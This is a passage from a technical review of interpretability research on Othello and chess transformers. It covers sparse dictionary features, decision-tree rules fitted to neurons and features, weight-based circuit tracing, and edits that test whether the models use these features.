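| Piece that an own pawn can capture | Own pawn can capture an opponent's piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where own queen or rook can give checkmate | Own queen or rook can give check there | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | Opponent's queen threatens mate in one there | 67.0% | 10.0% |

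The descriptions fit well for simple facts about pieces, which the network receives as input, and less well for tactics. In the third row, the rule tests for check although the description refers to checkmate, so even a perfect score would not have confirmed the description. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules that are broader than what the features represent. This is plausible, but it leaves the correct descriptions of these features unknown.

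Probes can also detect tactical concepts in chess engines when someone writes the labels first. *Playing Dumb* used linear probes for 172 concepts, including tactical patterns and king and queen safety. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy on Maia-2, though some of that accuracy may come from rare concepts, since a probe that never predicts a rare concept is nearly always right.

There seems to be no comparable study that learns a dictionary from a Go engine. The closest is *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), which breaks down the output of the value network in the Go engine KataGo into the effects of particular combinations of stones, rather than learning features from activations. Only a small share of the possible combinations mattered, but most of those involved many stones, which makes them hard to describe in words.

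## Fitting logical rules to every feature

Inspection covers only the features that a researcher looks at. Some studies instead use a program to describe every unit in a layer. The program lists yes-or-no facts about each position, fits a rule that uses these facts to predict when each unit is active, and scores the rule on new positions. Researchers first looked for such rules in OthelloGPT's own neurons.

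### The bag-of-heuristics account

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how Li and colleagues' network computes the board and then the legal moves. Their best guess is that it adds up many independent rules rather than using a single compact procedure. Each rule concerns a small part of the board and is often, but not always, right.

Their main example is neuron 421 in layer 1. In their notation, letters name rows and numbers name columns, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 run down one column. The rule is:

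*If the latest move is A4 AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

The rule only roughly matches how Othello works, because a move at A4 may flip discs along the row or a diagonal without flipping any in the column. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study behind the example, found 13 games out of 50 in which B4 or C4 did not end up as "yours" after the move. In six of them, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule predicts. In the other seven, at least one square was "mine", but the neuron was still active and pushed the representation the wrong way. Later layers corrected the mistake, usually by layer 3 or 4. The rule accounts for only 20–25% of one change to one square in one game, so the network must rely on much more than this rule.

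The evidence on legal moves is broader. The board has 1,036 flanking patterns, each of which makes one move legal. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99, measured on 60,000 positions. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of all patterns, or 90.6% if the F1 cutoff is lowered to 0.9. Some other neurons mostly track the move number.

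One reader of the post objected that a single algorithm can look like a bag of rules when it runs in parallel. A typical program for finding legal moves is a few nested loops, but running it involves many checks on particular squares, which would look unrelated if a network did them all at once. The important question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. The A4 rule is evidence against this, since the network does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. However, some shortcuts are probably unavoidable, because replaying a game can take 60 sequential steps and the network has only eight layers.

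*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tested a more specific set of rules with less success. Each rule stated that a certain number of discs in a certain direction, ending at a certain square, should flip. Maar matched neurons to these rules, then replaced every other neuron in a layer with its average activation. If the matched neurons did the flipping, the layer should still have marked the right discs as flipped. Most layers did no better than when Maar replaced all their neurons this way. Only the later layers did better, and many of their neurons matched a rule and so stayed intact.

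Maar calls this mild evidence against the account and says the code may contain a bug. The network may instead use rules of a different form. The A4 rule, for example, checks whether squares are occupied and not who owns them, so it does not fit Maar's template.

### Decision trees for neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each MLP neuron. Each tree checked up to four facts, one at a time, and then predicted the neuron's activation. The trees could use 320 facts: whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty, whether it was the latest move, and whether the latest move had flipped it.

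The paths that end in a high activation give the neuron's rule as an OR of ANDs. One clause might be "C0 is empty AND D1 is yours AND E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal (columns are numbered from 0). If a neuron responds to several such lines, its rule joins their clauses with OR.

Singh and colleagues scored each tree by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7. Trees did better than both a sparse linear model and an older rule-learning program. They fitted best in layers 5 and 6, where earlier work had found that the model predicts legal moves.

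The limit of four facts probably excludes some neurons with simple rules. A line that flanks *n* discs involves *n* + 2 squares, so a path of four facts cannot fully describe a line that flanks three. On the other hand, a rule with an R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of a neuron's variation unexplained, so "about half" refers to neurons that the rules approximate well.

Singh and colleagues also checked the rules by changing the network. When they replaced the well-described neurons' outputs with the values their trees predicted, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same outputs with their average values made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

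A finer test gave weaker results. The researchers switched off the neurons that matched one line making a move legal. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when that line was present, and by 0.031 when only a different line made the move legal. The paper's abstract describes the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger for the matching line, but that ratio applies only to large drops and holds best outside the central 16 squares. The rules therefore identify neurons that matter for a pattern, but those neurons also matter for other patterns, and the network has other ways of predicting the same move.

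### JumpReLU dictionaries for a smaller board

In a UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) fitted trees to dictionary features instead of neurons. The network plays Othello on a 6×6 board and has 6 layers and a width of 128. Zhang trained it on about 5.7 million random games. In a position with *k* legal moves, on average 99.62% of the network's top *k* predictions are legal.

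Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream after each layer, each with 8,192 features. All twelve dictionaries use an activation function called JumpReLU. If $z_i$ is the encoder's output for feature *i* and $\theta_i$ is a positive threshold that the dictionary learns, the feature's activation is

$$h_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

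Suppose a feature has encoder outputs of 0.5, 1.8 and 5 on three positions, and only the last position contains what the feature represents. An ordinary ReLU leaves the feature active on all three. Lowering the encoder's bias by 2 removes the two false activations but shrinks the real one to 3. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 gives 0, 0 and 5.

Like the gate in a gated autoencoder, the threshold acts as a step function, so a single input gives it no gradient. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, solved this by averaging the loss over many inputs. As the threshold moves past some of their encoder outputs, the average loss changes smoothly. The method estimates this change from the outputs in a narrow window around the threshold. In this version, the threshold rises only if the activations just above it reduce the reconstruction error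 by less than they add to the sparsity penalty.

Only the sparsity penalty adjusts Zhang's thresholds. Changing the penalty's weight made almost no difference because the optimizer rescales each parameter's gradient. Zhang concludes that each layer settles at its "natural" level of sparsity. This is doubtful because the penalty can only raise the thresholds, so where they stop must depend partly on the optimizer and on when training ends. Zhang also found that with the optimizer's usual momentum setting, the thresholds overshot and accuracy fell from 99.5% to about 98.4%.

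Zhang first tried TopK autoencoders, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. These activate a fixed number of features, so simple positions near the start or end of a game used as many as complicated ones. Zhang dropped them because this added noise and made features much harder to interpret. With JumpReLU, about 15 features were active in simple positions and about 40 in complex ones.

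The thesis gives no figures for the TopK trials. The objection applies only to using a fixed number of active features for each position. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. Zhang does not report trying this method.

The training loss was also unusual:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_0.$$

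Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the network's loss in predicting the next move with the dictionary in place. The loss does not require the dictionary to reproduce the original activations.

### Rules by layer

For each feature that was active often enough, Zhang then fitted a decision tree to predict when it was active. The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no descriptors, covering the contents of each square by colour and by owner, the discs that the latest move flipped, recent moves, which squares had appeared in the move list, the stage of the game and various counts. Each path could check up to ten descriptors. Zhang kept the shallowest tree that reached an F1 score of 0.99, or the best one if none did.

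| Layer | Transcoder features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Autoencoder features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
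| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% |

The share of features with near-perfect rules falls with each layer in both kinds of dictionary. Zhang takes this to mean that early layers hold simple facts and later ones build complex representations. With a cutoff of 0.90, however, the decline is not steady, and the layer 5 transcoder has a higher share than those in layers 2, 3 and 4. Zhang points out that most of that transcoder's rules are deep trees that are hard to read, and this is a fair reason to prefer the stricter cutoff.

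The 58.1% is 150 of the 258 features that Zhang could analyse, but 543 features were active at least occasionally. Those 150 are 28% of the 543, which is still well above the 9% in layer 1.

Many of the early features record that a square has not yet been played. One autoencoder feature in layer 0 is active until someone plays square 8, and similar features in layers 2 and 3 track squares 16 and 27. A transcoder feature in layer 0 is active until either of two opening moves is played. Outside the four centre squares, "not yet played" means "empty", which is also what Huben's first dictionary found most easily. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* explains that some attention heads in layer 0 of the 8×8 network already carry this information to later positions in the move list.

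Features that track who owns a disc may have little chance of passing the 0.99 cutoff. Zhang's linear probes for "mine", "yours" and empty improved from 79.0% accuracy in layer 0 to 98.0% in layer 4, so even there the network's representation of the board seems to be slightly wrong. A feature that followed this representation would copy its mistakes and score lower against the true board. One layer 4 feature fits the simple rule "square 8 holds an enemy disc" with an F1 score of 0.959, which is too low to count as near-perfect. Part of the decline could therefore come from a shift from facts in the move list, which the network can record exactly, to facts it has to work out.

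Other features describe larger patterns. One in layer 1 is active near the end of the game, when the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. Another, in layer 2, is active only when all four corners and three of the edges are full, and it has 29 duplicates in the same transcoder. Duplicates are also common in the layer 0 autoencoder, where 617 features share 312 different rules, so the features in its 35.8% may represent far fewer distinct facts.

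### The effect of balanced samples

To fit the trees, Zhang took equal numbers of positions where a feature was active and inactive. This is a sensible way to train a classifier for rare events, but it inflates F1 scores if the test positions are balanced as well. Suppose a feature is active on a share *q* of positions, and its rule catches a share *r* of these and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the rest. Then

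$$F_1 = \frac{2qr}{q(1+r) + (1-q)f}.$$

With *r* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, the score is 0.99 on a balanced sample. For a feature that is active on 1% of positions, the score is only 0.66, because in 10,000 positions the rule produces 99 hits and 99 false alarms. To score 0.99 at that rate, it would have to produce no more than about one false alarm.

Zhang describes the balanced sampling, then reports "validation F1" without mentioning a return to natural rates, so the scores most likely come from balanced samples. Many of the rules would then do worse on ordinary games. Rules with no false positives would keep their scores, and these probably include the rules for many of the "not yet played" features.

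Balanced scoring probably doesn't explain the whole trend across layers. Dividing L0 by the number of features that are ever active gives the average rate at which they activate. For autoencoders, this rate is between 3% and 5% in every layer, so scoring at natural rates would probably lower the scores by similar amounts in every layer. For transcoders, it is 2.5% in layer 0, 1.3% in layer 1 and 7.2% in layer 5. Scoring at natural rates would lower the early transcoders' scores most, so the decline across transcoder layers might be less steep than it looks.

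### Why accurate predictions are not enough

With one dictionary in place, the network's accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%. Zhang argues that features without a clear rule must therefore reflect the network's own representation, not a flaw in the dictionary. But a dictionary can preserve a network's predictions without splitting its activations correctly.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some autoencoders on GPT-2 small, a language model, to preserve only the model's output and others, in the usual way, to rebuild its activations. An output-trained autoencoder and a usual one that raised the model's loss by about the same amount had L0 values of 27.5 and 69.4, respectively. However, the output-trained one led to much larger errors in the activations of later layers, which suggests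 that the model was reaching similar predictions through different computations. Output-trained autoencoders also learned quite different features when the researchers changed the random seed, while the usual kind learned similar ones.

Braun and colleagues largely fixed both problems by adding a penalty for errors in later layers. Zhang did not use this penalty and does not report reconstruction errors or a comparison between seeds.

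The risk may be greater in Zhang's case because the dictionaries are so large. A transcoder with 8,192 features has 16 times as many hidden units as the MLP layer it replaces, and it trains on the same task as the network, so it could learn facts about Othello that the original layer never computed. Zhang's interventions on a few features do not rule this out, since later layers could also respond to features that the transcoder had introduced.

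In layer 5, an average of 228 features are active at once in the transcoder and 256 in the autoencoder, but the vectors they describe have only 128 numbers. Any such vector can be described with at most 128 directions, so these dictionaries are not sparse in any useful sense. The lack of clear rules for their features may be due to the method failing in that layer rather than the network's representation being especially complex.

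### Features that no rule fits

To find out why some features lacked a good rule, Zhang compared each tree with a random forest of 100 trees. If the forest reached an F1 score of 0.9 and the single tree did not, Zhang attributed the failure to the tree's simplicity. If neither reached 0.9, Zhang attributed it to the descriptors. By this test, the descriptors were inadequate for 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of autoencoder features. A single tree was enough for about 70% of each type.

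The 70% figure is inconsistent with the results by layer, where only 50% of autoencoder features have a tree with a score above 0.90. The two analyses must have used different samples or scoring, and the share of autoencoder features that lack a good rule could be well above 20%.

When a rule fits a feature badly, it is also hard to tell whether the descriptors are poor or the classifier is weak. The descriptors already include the content of every square, which determines every other fact about the current position, but a forest can still fail if a feature depends on too many squares at once. For example, "this move is legal" is an OR over lines in up to eight directions, and Zhang's descriptors seem to include only counts and other summaries of legal moves. Zhang and colleagues found features for single legal moves in the last MLP layer of their network, so adding one descriptor for each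 possible move would be an easy and obvious test.

Some of the features without exact rules are important for prediction. Zhang removed the least active features from each transcoder, stopping just before accuracy fell below roughly 99.5%. This left 800 features in layer 5, only two of which had a rule with a score above 0.99.

Zhang attributes the difference between these results and those of Singh and colleagues to superposition. On this view, raw neurons mix several meanings, which limits trees to an R² of about 0.8, while sparse features allow F1 scores above 0.99. But R² measures how well a tree predicts the strength of an activation, whereas F1 here measures only how well it predicts whether a feature is active. Zhang's trees were also deeper, used twice as many descriptors and covered a smaller board. The 610 neurons that Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found had already passed 0.99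 without a dictionary. A fair comparison would fit the same trees to the neurons and the transcoder features of one network and score both at natural rates.

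## Tests of whether the model uses the features

A rule can describe exactly when a feature is active even if the network never uses that feature to predict moves. Later layers read the residual stream through their weights. If those weights are perpendicular to a feature's direction, the feature can track a square's state perfectly without affecting those layers. The network may also encode the same fact in two places and use only one of them.

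*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) looks for game sequences that lead chess models to predict illegal moves. On these sequences, the board that a probe read from the activations was more accurate than the model's prediction, which suggests that the model had information about the position but made little use of it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models: editing a feature that is a good sign of some behaviour may have little effect on that behaviour.

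Researchers have tested whether game models use these features by tracing the features' contributions through the network's weights or by editing the features and observing how the predictions change. Tracing leaves the network's activations unchanged, while editing can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. However, tracing relies on approximations, and only editing directly tests whether the predictions depend on a feature.

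### Tracing features through the weights

He and colleagues can trace features from one layer to the next because their dictionaries cover the output of every attention and MLP step. The vector that a layer reads is the sum of all earlier outputs, so replacing each output with its features turns the vector at move *j* into one long sum:

$$x_j \approx \sum_k a_{k,j}\, d_k,$$

where $a_{k,j}$ is the activation of feature *k* at move *j* and $d_k$ is its direction.

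An attention head copies a linear transformation of this vector from an earlier move *j* to the current move *i*, with a weight $A_{ij}$. The contribution of feature *k* to a feature *Y* in the attention output is therefore

$$A_{ij}\; a_{k,j}\; e_Y^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_k,$$

where $e_Y$ is the row of the encoder that detects *Y*, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ are the head's weights. Adding up these contributions over all heads, moves and features gives *Y*'s encoder output before the bias. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, along with the factor that rescales the residual stream before each step.

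The attention weights themselves depend on a score for each pair of moves. The score is a product of two residual-stream vectors, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_k \sum_l a_{k,i}\, a_{l,j}\; d_k^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} d_l.$$

This explains a single score but not the final weight, because the softmax function makes each weight depend on the scores for all the moves. A pair of features can raise one move's score while that move's weight falls, if the other moves' scores rise more.

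MLP steps are harder to trace because they are not linear. Common activation functions multiply a neuron's input *z* by a gate σ(*z*). For ReLU, the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues calculate the gates from the full input, hold them fixed, and assign each earlier feature what they call its *approximate direct contribution*:

$$\text{ADC}_Y(k) = e_Y^{\top} W_{\text{out}} \big[\, (W_{\text{in}}\, a_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x) \,\big].$$

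### How the network registers a flip

The clearest example concerns three moves on a diagonal. White plays at d-2 on move 6, Black plays at c-3 on move 7, and White plays at b-4 on move 8, which flips the black disc between them. A feature in the layer 1 MLP is active after move 8 and represents c-3 as White's. The three features that contribute most to it are attention features from layer 0, one for each disc. Attention heads also supply the discs' colours, so the MLP can recognise the pattern white, black, white.

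He et al. conclude that the MLP acts as an AND gate. For example, a hypothetical neuron could compute ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 2), where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 if the right disc is in place and 0 if not. The neuron outputs 1 if all three discs are in place and 0 otherwise. When it is active, its ReLU gate is open and the three discs contribute equally.

The network then has to combine this flip with what it already knew about the board. He and colleagues traced the most active feature in the layer 2 attention output after move 8, which represents six squares. They call discs "mine" if they belong to the player who has just moved, the reverse of Nanda and colleagues' labels, so White's discs are "mine" after moves 6 and 8 and Black's are "mine" after move 7. The three main contributions were:

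| Source | What it represented there | What it became after move 8 | Attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6, by White | d-2 is mine | d-2 is mine | 5 |
| Move 7, by Black | Three squares from c-2 to e-4 are mine | The same squares are the opponent's | 2 |
| Move 8, by White | c-3 is mine after the flip | c-3 is mine | 5 |

Head 5 seems to copy from the same player's moves and keep the labels, while head 2 copies from the opponent's moves and switches the labels. In each row, the listed head accounts for 105% to 113% of the contribution, so the other heads slightly counteract it. He et al. also examined how a layer 1 head selects the opponent's moves. The feature pairs that most affect its score represent each move's colour and information about the move's place in the list.

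These circuits explain how a flip could reach the board representation, but they come from a few inputs. The three contributors in the table also account for only a small part of the layer 2 feature's activation. He et al. attribute most of the rest to other features with nearly the same meaning.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) notes that about 60 to 100 features are active at once in these dictionaries, although the activations have only 128 dimensions. In the Anthropic researchers' experience, features in dictionaries this dense tend to have mixed meanings when weakly active. A contribution from a weakly active feature labelled "d-2 is mine" may therefore have little to do with d-2. The researchers suggest that sparser dictionaries might give clearer circuits that better predict the effect of removing a feature.

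### Where tracing fails

He et al. compared their approximation for MLPs with *direct patching*, which removes one earlier feature and recalculates only the MLP. They took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers for ten inputs, 180 features in all, and used each method to list the five most important contributors to each feature. They measured overlap as the number of contributors on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.68, so the methods typically agreed on about four of the five contributors, which would give an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

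The agreement is fairly good, but the test covers only one step of the network. It doesn't show that removing the contributors would change the predicted moves.

The approximation can also miss the cause entirely. For one feature in the layer 4 MLP, it gave most of the credit to constant bias terms in the dictionaries instead of to any feature. He and colleagues suspect an OR gate, such as

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

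If *a* and *b* are both 1, the ReLU's input is −1 and its gate is closed, so the approximation attributes the output to the constant 1 and not to *a* or *b*. Patching single features doesn't detect them either, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. If only *a* is 1, patching detects it because removing it changes the output to 0, but the approximation still attributes nothing to it.

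A move is legal if any one of several lines makes it legal (a logical OR), so the method may work better for flips in early layers than for legal moves in late layers.

### A 6×6 network traced from its weights alone

In a later experiment, someone traced circuits in an even smaller OthelloGPT without running it on any games. The network plays on a 6×6 board and has 3 layers and about 600,000 parameters, and its top prediction is legal 99.3% of the time. The dictionaries cover every attention and MLP step as well as the rescaling before each step, and all have a loss recovered of at least 94%. For most steps, the relevance of an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *f* is the dot product

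$$R(f, u) = e_f \cdot d_u,$$

where $e_f$ is the direction that detects *f* and $d_u$ is the direction that *u* adds to the residual stream. For attention, the calculation first passes $d_u$ through the head's weights.

Tracing the most relevant features back from the prediction "A1" revealed the pattern "A1 is empty, A2 is theirs, A3 is mine", which makes A1 legal. A later feature combined this pattern with the equivalent one for A1, B1 and C1, and features for an occupied A1 had a negative effect on it. This structure is close to an OR of ANDs, the form of the rules found by using decision trees to describe OthelloGPT's neurons.

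The same search found a feature that was active on boards where A1 was legal but made the model less likely to predict A1. There were similar features for other squares. The experimenter suggested that they help even out the probabilities when many moves are legal, noting that they were inactive before the final move of the game. A researcher who looked only at when such a feature is active would probably assume that it promotes the move.

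Relevance calculated from weights shows only a possible influence, because two features can have a large dot product without ever being active in the same position. The experimenter partly addressed this by checking how often some features were active together, but left patching tests of the circuits to future work.

### Editing features in a single Othello game

Zhang ran six experiments on features of the 6×6 network described earlier, four with transcoders and two with autoencoders. Each experiment changed the activations of one or more features and let the effects pass through the later layers. All six used the same 32-move game.

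The network learned from random games, so it should give every legal move the same probability. Replaying Zhang's game therefore shows what each probability should be after a perfect edit, and the last column lists these targets. Squares are numbered from 0 to 35.

| Edit | Probability measured | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 transcoder: swap "latest move is 32" and "latest move is 18" | Move legal only after 18 | 0.05% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
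| Layer 4 transcoder: zero nine features for an enemy disc on 8 | Move legal only if that disc changes sides | 0.02% | 7.37% | 12.5% |
| Layer 0 transcoder: zero "19 not yet played" at move 3 | Move 19 | 40.5% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Layer 1 transcoder: zero a feature with a complex rule | All legal moves | 75.1% | 91.4% | None |
| Layer 2 autoencoder: zero "16 not yet played" | Move 16, after eight moves | 9.53% | 0.02% | 0% |
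| Layer 4 autoencoder: zero ten features for an enemy disc on 20 | Four moves legal only if that disc changes sides | 19.98% | 34.06% | 40% |

The swap produced the most convincing result. Afterward, the probability of the newly legal move was almost exactly right, and the combined probability of the two moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. In this position, the network clearly used the two features to determine which move had just been played.

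The "not yet played" features also have strong effects. Removing the feature for square 16 lowered the probability of playing there by more than 90% at all 14 points where the move was legal. Removing the feature for square 19 at a single point only halved the probability of that move, but removing it throughout the game kept the probability below 0.11% from move 9 to move 13.

The evidence on disc ownership is weaker. Zeroing the nine features for square 8 gave the newly legal move more than half of its target probability. But the probability of two other moves, which should have become illegal, fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%. Zeroing just three features lowered it further, to 17.48%, while the newly legal move reached 5.55%. The network's predictions seem to fall between those for the original board and those for the altered one.

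The same edit had almost no effect in layers 2 and 3, where the new move reached only 0.07% and 0.01%. Zhang suggests that later layers may have restored the missing information or that other features in those layers also carried it. Zeroing the relevant features in layers 2, 3 and 4 together would help distinguish these explanations, because the network would be less able to recover the information.

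The network gave some probability to illegal moves even before the edits. Before the edit to square 20, it gave 20% to four moves that were illegal in the real position. Before the layer 1 edit, it gave about 25% to illegal moves, most of it to a square that was already occupied. The network's high accuracy doesn't rule this out, because accuracy ignores how much probability each move gets. Zhang interprets the layer 1 result as a feature that made the prediction worse. The transcoder could have introduced this mistake, so it would be useful to know whether the original network makes it too.

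In the controls, zeroing an unrelated feature changed the measured probabilities by at most 0.4 percentage points. This helps rule out a general disturbance to the model as the cause of the edits' effects. However, the edits to squares 8 and 20 changed nine and ten features, respectively, so a fairer control would zero the same number of unrelated features with similar activations.

Zhang chose the cases by hand and acknowledges that they need to be repeated on more games. The cases show that individual features can affect predictions, but not how often this happens.

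### Features for check in ChessGPT

Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 features from one of Karvonen and colleagues' ChessGPT dictionaries. All 30 had scored as perfect detectors of whether the player to move is in check.

Some features have a narrower meaning. One is active when a knight gives check, another when a rook or queen attacks from the side, and two when a rook or queen attacks from above the king. Kutasov and Steinberg found these meanings by listing simple facts about each check, such as which piece was attacking and from where, and keeping those that were true in most of the positions that activated a feature most strongly. Many features had less intuitive descriptions, and even the clear ones had exceptions.

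The features also depend on the format of the text. Kutasov and Steinberg divided the characters of a game record into seven types, such as full stops, piece letters and spaces. Almost half of all features in the dictionary nearly always had their strong activations at a single type of character. Karvonen and colleagues had tested the 30 check features at the full stop before White's move, but several of these features were mainly active at other characters.

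To find out whether the features affect predictions, Kutasov and Steinberg set all 30 to 30% of their maximum activations. They kept the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the edited vector was

$$x' = x + \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i.$$

This separates the effect of the edit from the autoencoder's errors. The edit greatly increased the score for "K", the letter that begins a king move, whether or not White was in check. A player in check often has to move the king, so the network responded much as it should.

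However, the edit also raised the scores of characters that cannot come next in the text. Kutasov and Steinberg attribute this to the features that belong to other points in the record. The edit activated all 30 features, which a real check would never do, since they represent attacks by different pieces from different directions. Kutasov and Steinberg do not report a comparison with 30 unrelated features. A more specific test would activate only the feature for an attack from above and measure whether the predicted king moves leave that column.

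Almost none of these features are active when the plus sign is missing from the text, but about 60% of the network's predicted moves are still legal, compared with nearly 100% when the plus sign is there. Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected a larger drop if the check had no effect on its predictions, though they give no figure for this. The network also predicts the plus sign correctly about 97% of the time, so it can usually detect a check before the symbol appears.

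The features can therefore make ChessGPT act as if White is in check, but the network also seems able to detect check without them.

### Comparing an edit with a real change to the board

Leela Chess Zero receives the board directly, so researchers can compare editing a feature with moving or removing the actual piece. Lin and colleagues did this in a position where White could checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%.

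Removing White's own pawn from g2 raised the move's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the early feature that detected it raised the probability almost as much, to 90.6%. This is strong evidence that the feature carries the information about the pawn that later layers use, at least in this position.

A feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook also behaved as expected. It was active on g7 but not on h7, where White could give mate. Copying its activation to h7 lowered the probability of the capture to 9.32%.

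Individual features mattered less when several had similar functions. Three attention features carried information from White's bishop on d3 to h7. Blocking this connection for all three lowered the probability of the capture only to 23.35%. Subtracting twice their normal output lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the features' effect instead of just removing it, so it doesn't show how much the network normally relies on them.

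### Edits along probe directions

Researchers used probes to edit game models' activations before they tried dictionary features. Li and colleagues changed OthelloGPT's activations until their probe decoded a board with one square altered, then checked the model's predictions against the legal moves on that board. Nanda and colleagues found that adding a probe direction to the activations was enough to make such an edit. Lee and colleagues combined edits to several squares by adding the vectors for each edit.

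In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the edits succeeded mostly in OthelloGPT's middle layers and early in games. They also don't require an exact direction. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on games with different rules. A probe for one set of rules could edit boards under another almost as well as that set's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. A dictionary feature might therefore be useful for editing even if its direction differs from the probe's.

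Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, provide the closest comparison between probes and dictionaries. They trained a 12-layer chess network on 94 million games from Lichess, and a gated autoencoder with 12,288 features for each layer. For each test position, they took the square that the network considered most likely to come next, and tried to erase the piece standing there from its representation of the board. If *w* is the probe direction for that piece on that square, the edit is

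$$x' = x - 0.5\, \lVert \text{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The test measured how much probability the network gave to moves that were legal without the piece. With no edit, this was 41.0%, because the network gave some probability to moves by other pieces. Probe edits raised it to 88.8%. A push of the same length in a random direction left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the result depends on the direction of the push and not just its size.

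Davis and colleagues also tried two kinds of edit based on the autoencoders. For one, they trained a probe on the feature activations and used the decoder to turn its weights into a direction in the residual stream. For the other, they used the difference between the average feature activations with and without the piece. Across more than 400,000 edits, both scored only slightly above the 41.0% for no edit. The edits therefore achieved almost nothing, although the paper's abstract describes the result as a 41% success rate.

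The comparison uses the same network, scoring and scale for both methods, but it doesn't test the kind of edit that Zhang made. The autoencoder edits add a fixed combination of many features for each piece and square, regardless of which features are active. Suppose feature A detects a knight in half of the relevant positions and feature B detects it in the other half, each with an activation of 10. The average difference is 5 for each feature. When only A is active, removing the knight requires subtracting 10 from A, but the fixed edit subtracts equal amounts from A and B, even though B is already zero.

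The dictionaries may also have been poor. Probes on their features recovered the board no more accurately than ordinary probes on layer 3, and often less accurately than probes on the network's initial input vectors. This is surprisingly poor given how much of the board Karvonen and colleagues recovered from their dictionaries. Davis and colleagues think the autoencoders combined unrelated facts because nothing in their training rewards separating pieces and squares.

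Davis and colleagues also found in an earlier preprint that probe edits worked best in layers before those where the probes were most accurate. To compare methods fairly, researchers should therefore choose the layer and edit strength separately for each one, based on how well its edits work.

No study seems to have compared edits along probe directions with edits to the currently active features on the same positions. Zhang describes features as more precise targets than probe directions, but removing one enemy disc required editing nine or ten features, while a probe needs only one direction. Zhang also trained accurate probes on the same network, so this comparison would need little new work. It could measure how much probability the model gives to moves that are legal on the altered board, and whether the probes' readings for the other squares stay the same.

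## Why dictionary features and probe directions differ

Probes can read almost every square from OthelloGPT's activations, but Huben found single features for only 9 of 180 board facts at first and 33 at best. The cause could be how autoencoders learn, the statistics of Othello games, or a mistaken assumption that the network represents single squares. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and whether better training would close the gap depends on which ones are.

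### How the loss rewards combinations

Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that an L1 penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn common combinations of facts even when the network stores each fact separately. In an invented example, facts A and B lie on the perpendicular unit directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1) when both are true. Two separate features reconstruct this with activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. A single feature for "A and B", with the direction (1, 1)/√2, reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

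If the dictionary has room for a third feature, it can take advantage of this by learning "A only", "B only" and "both":

$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad f_B = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad f_{AB} = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big).$$

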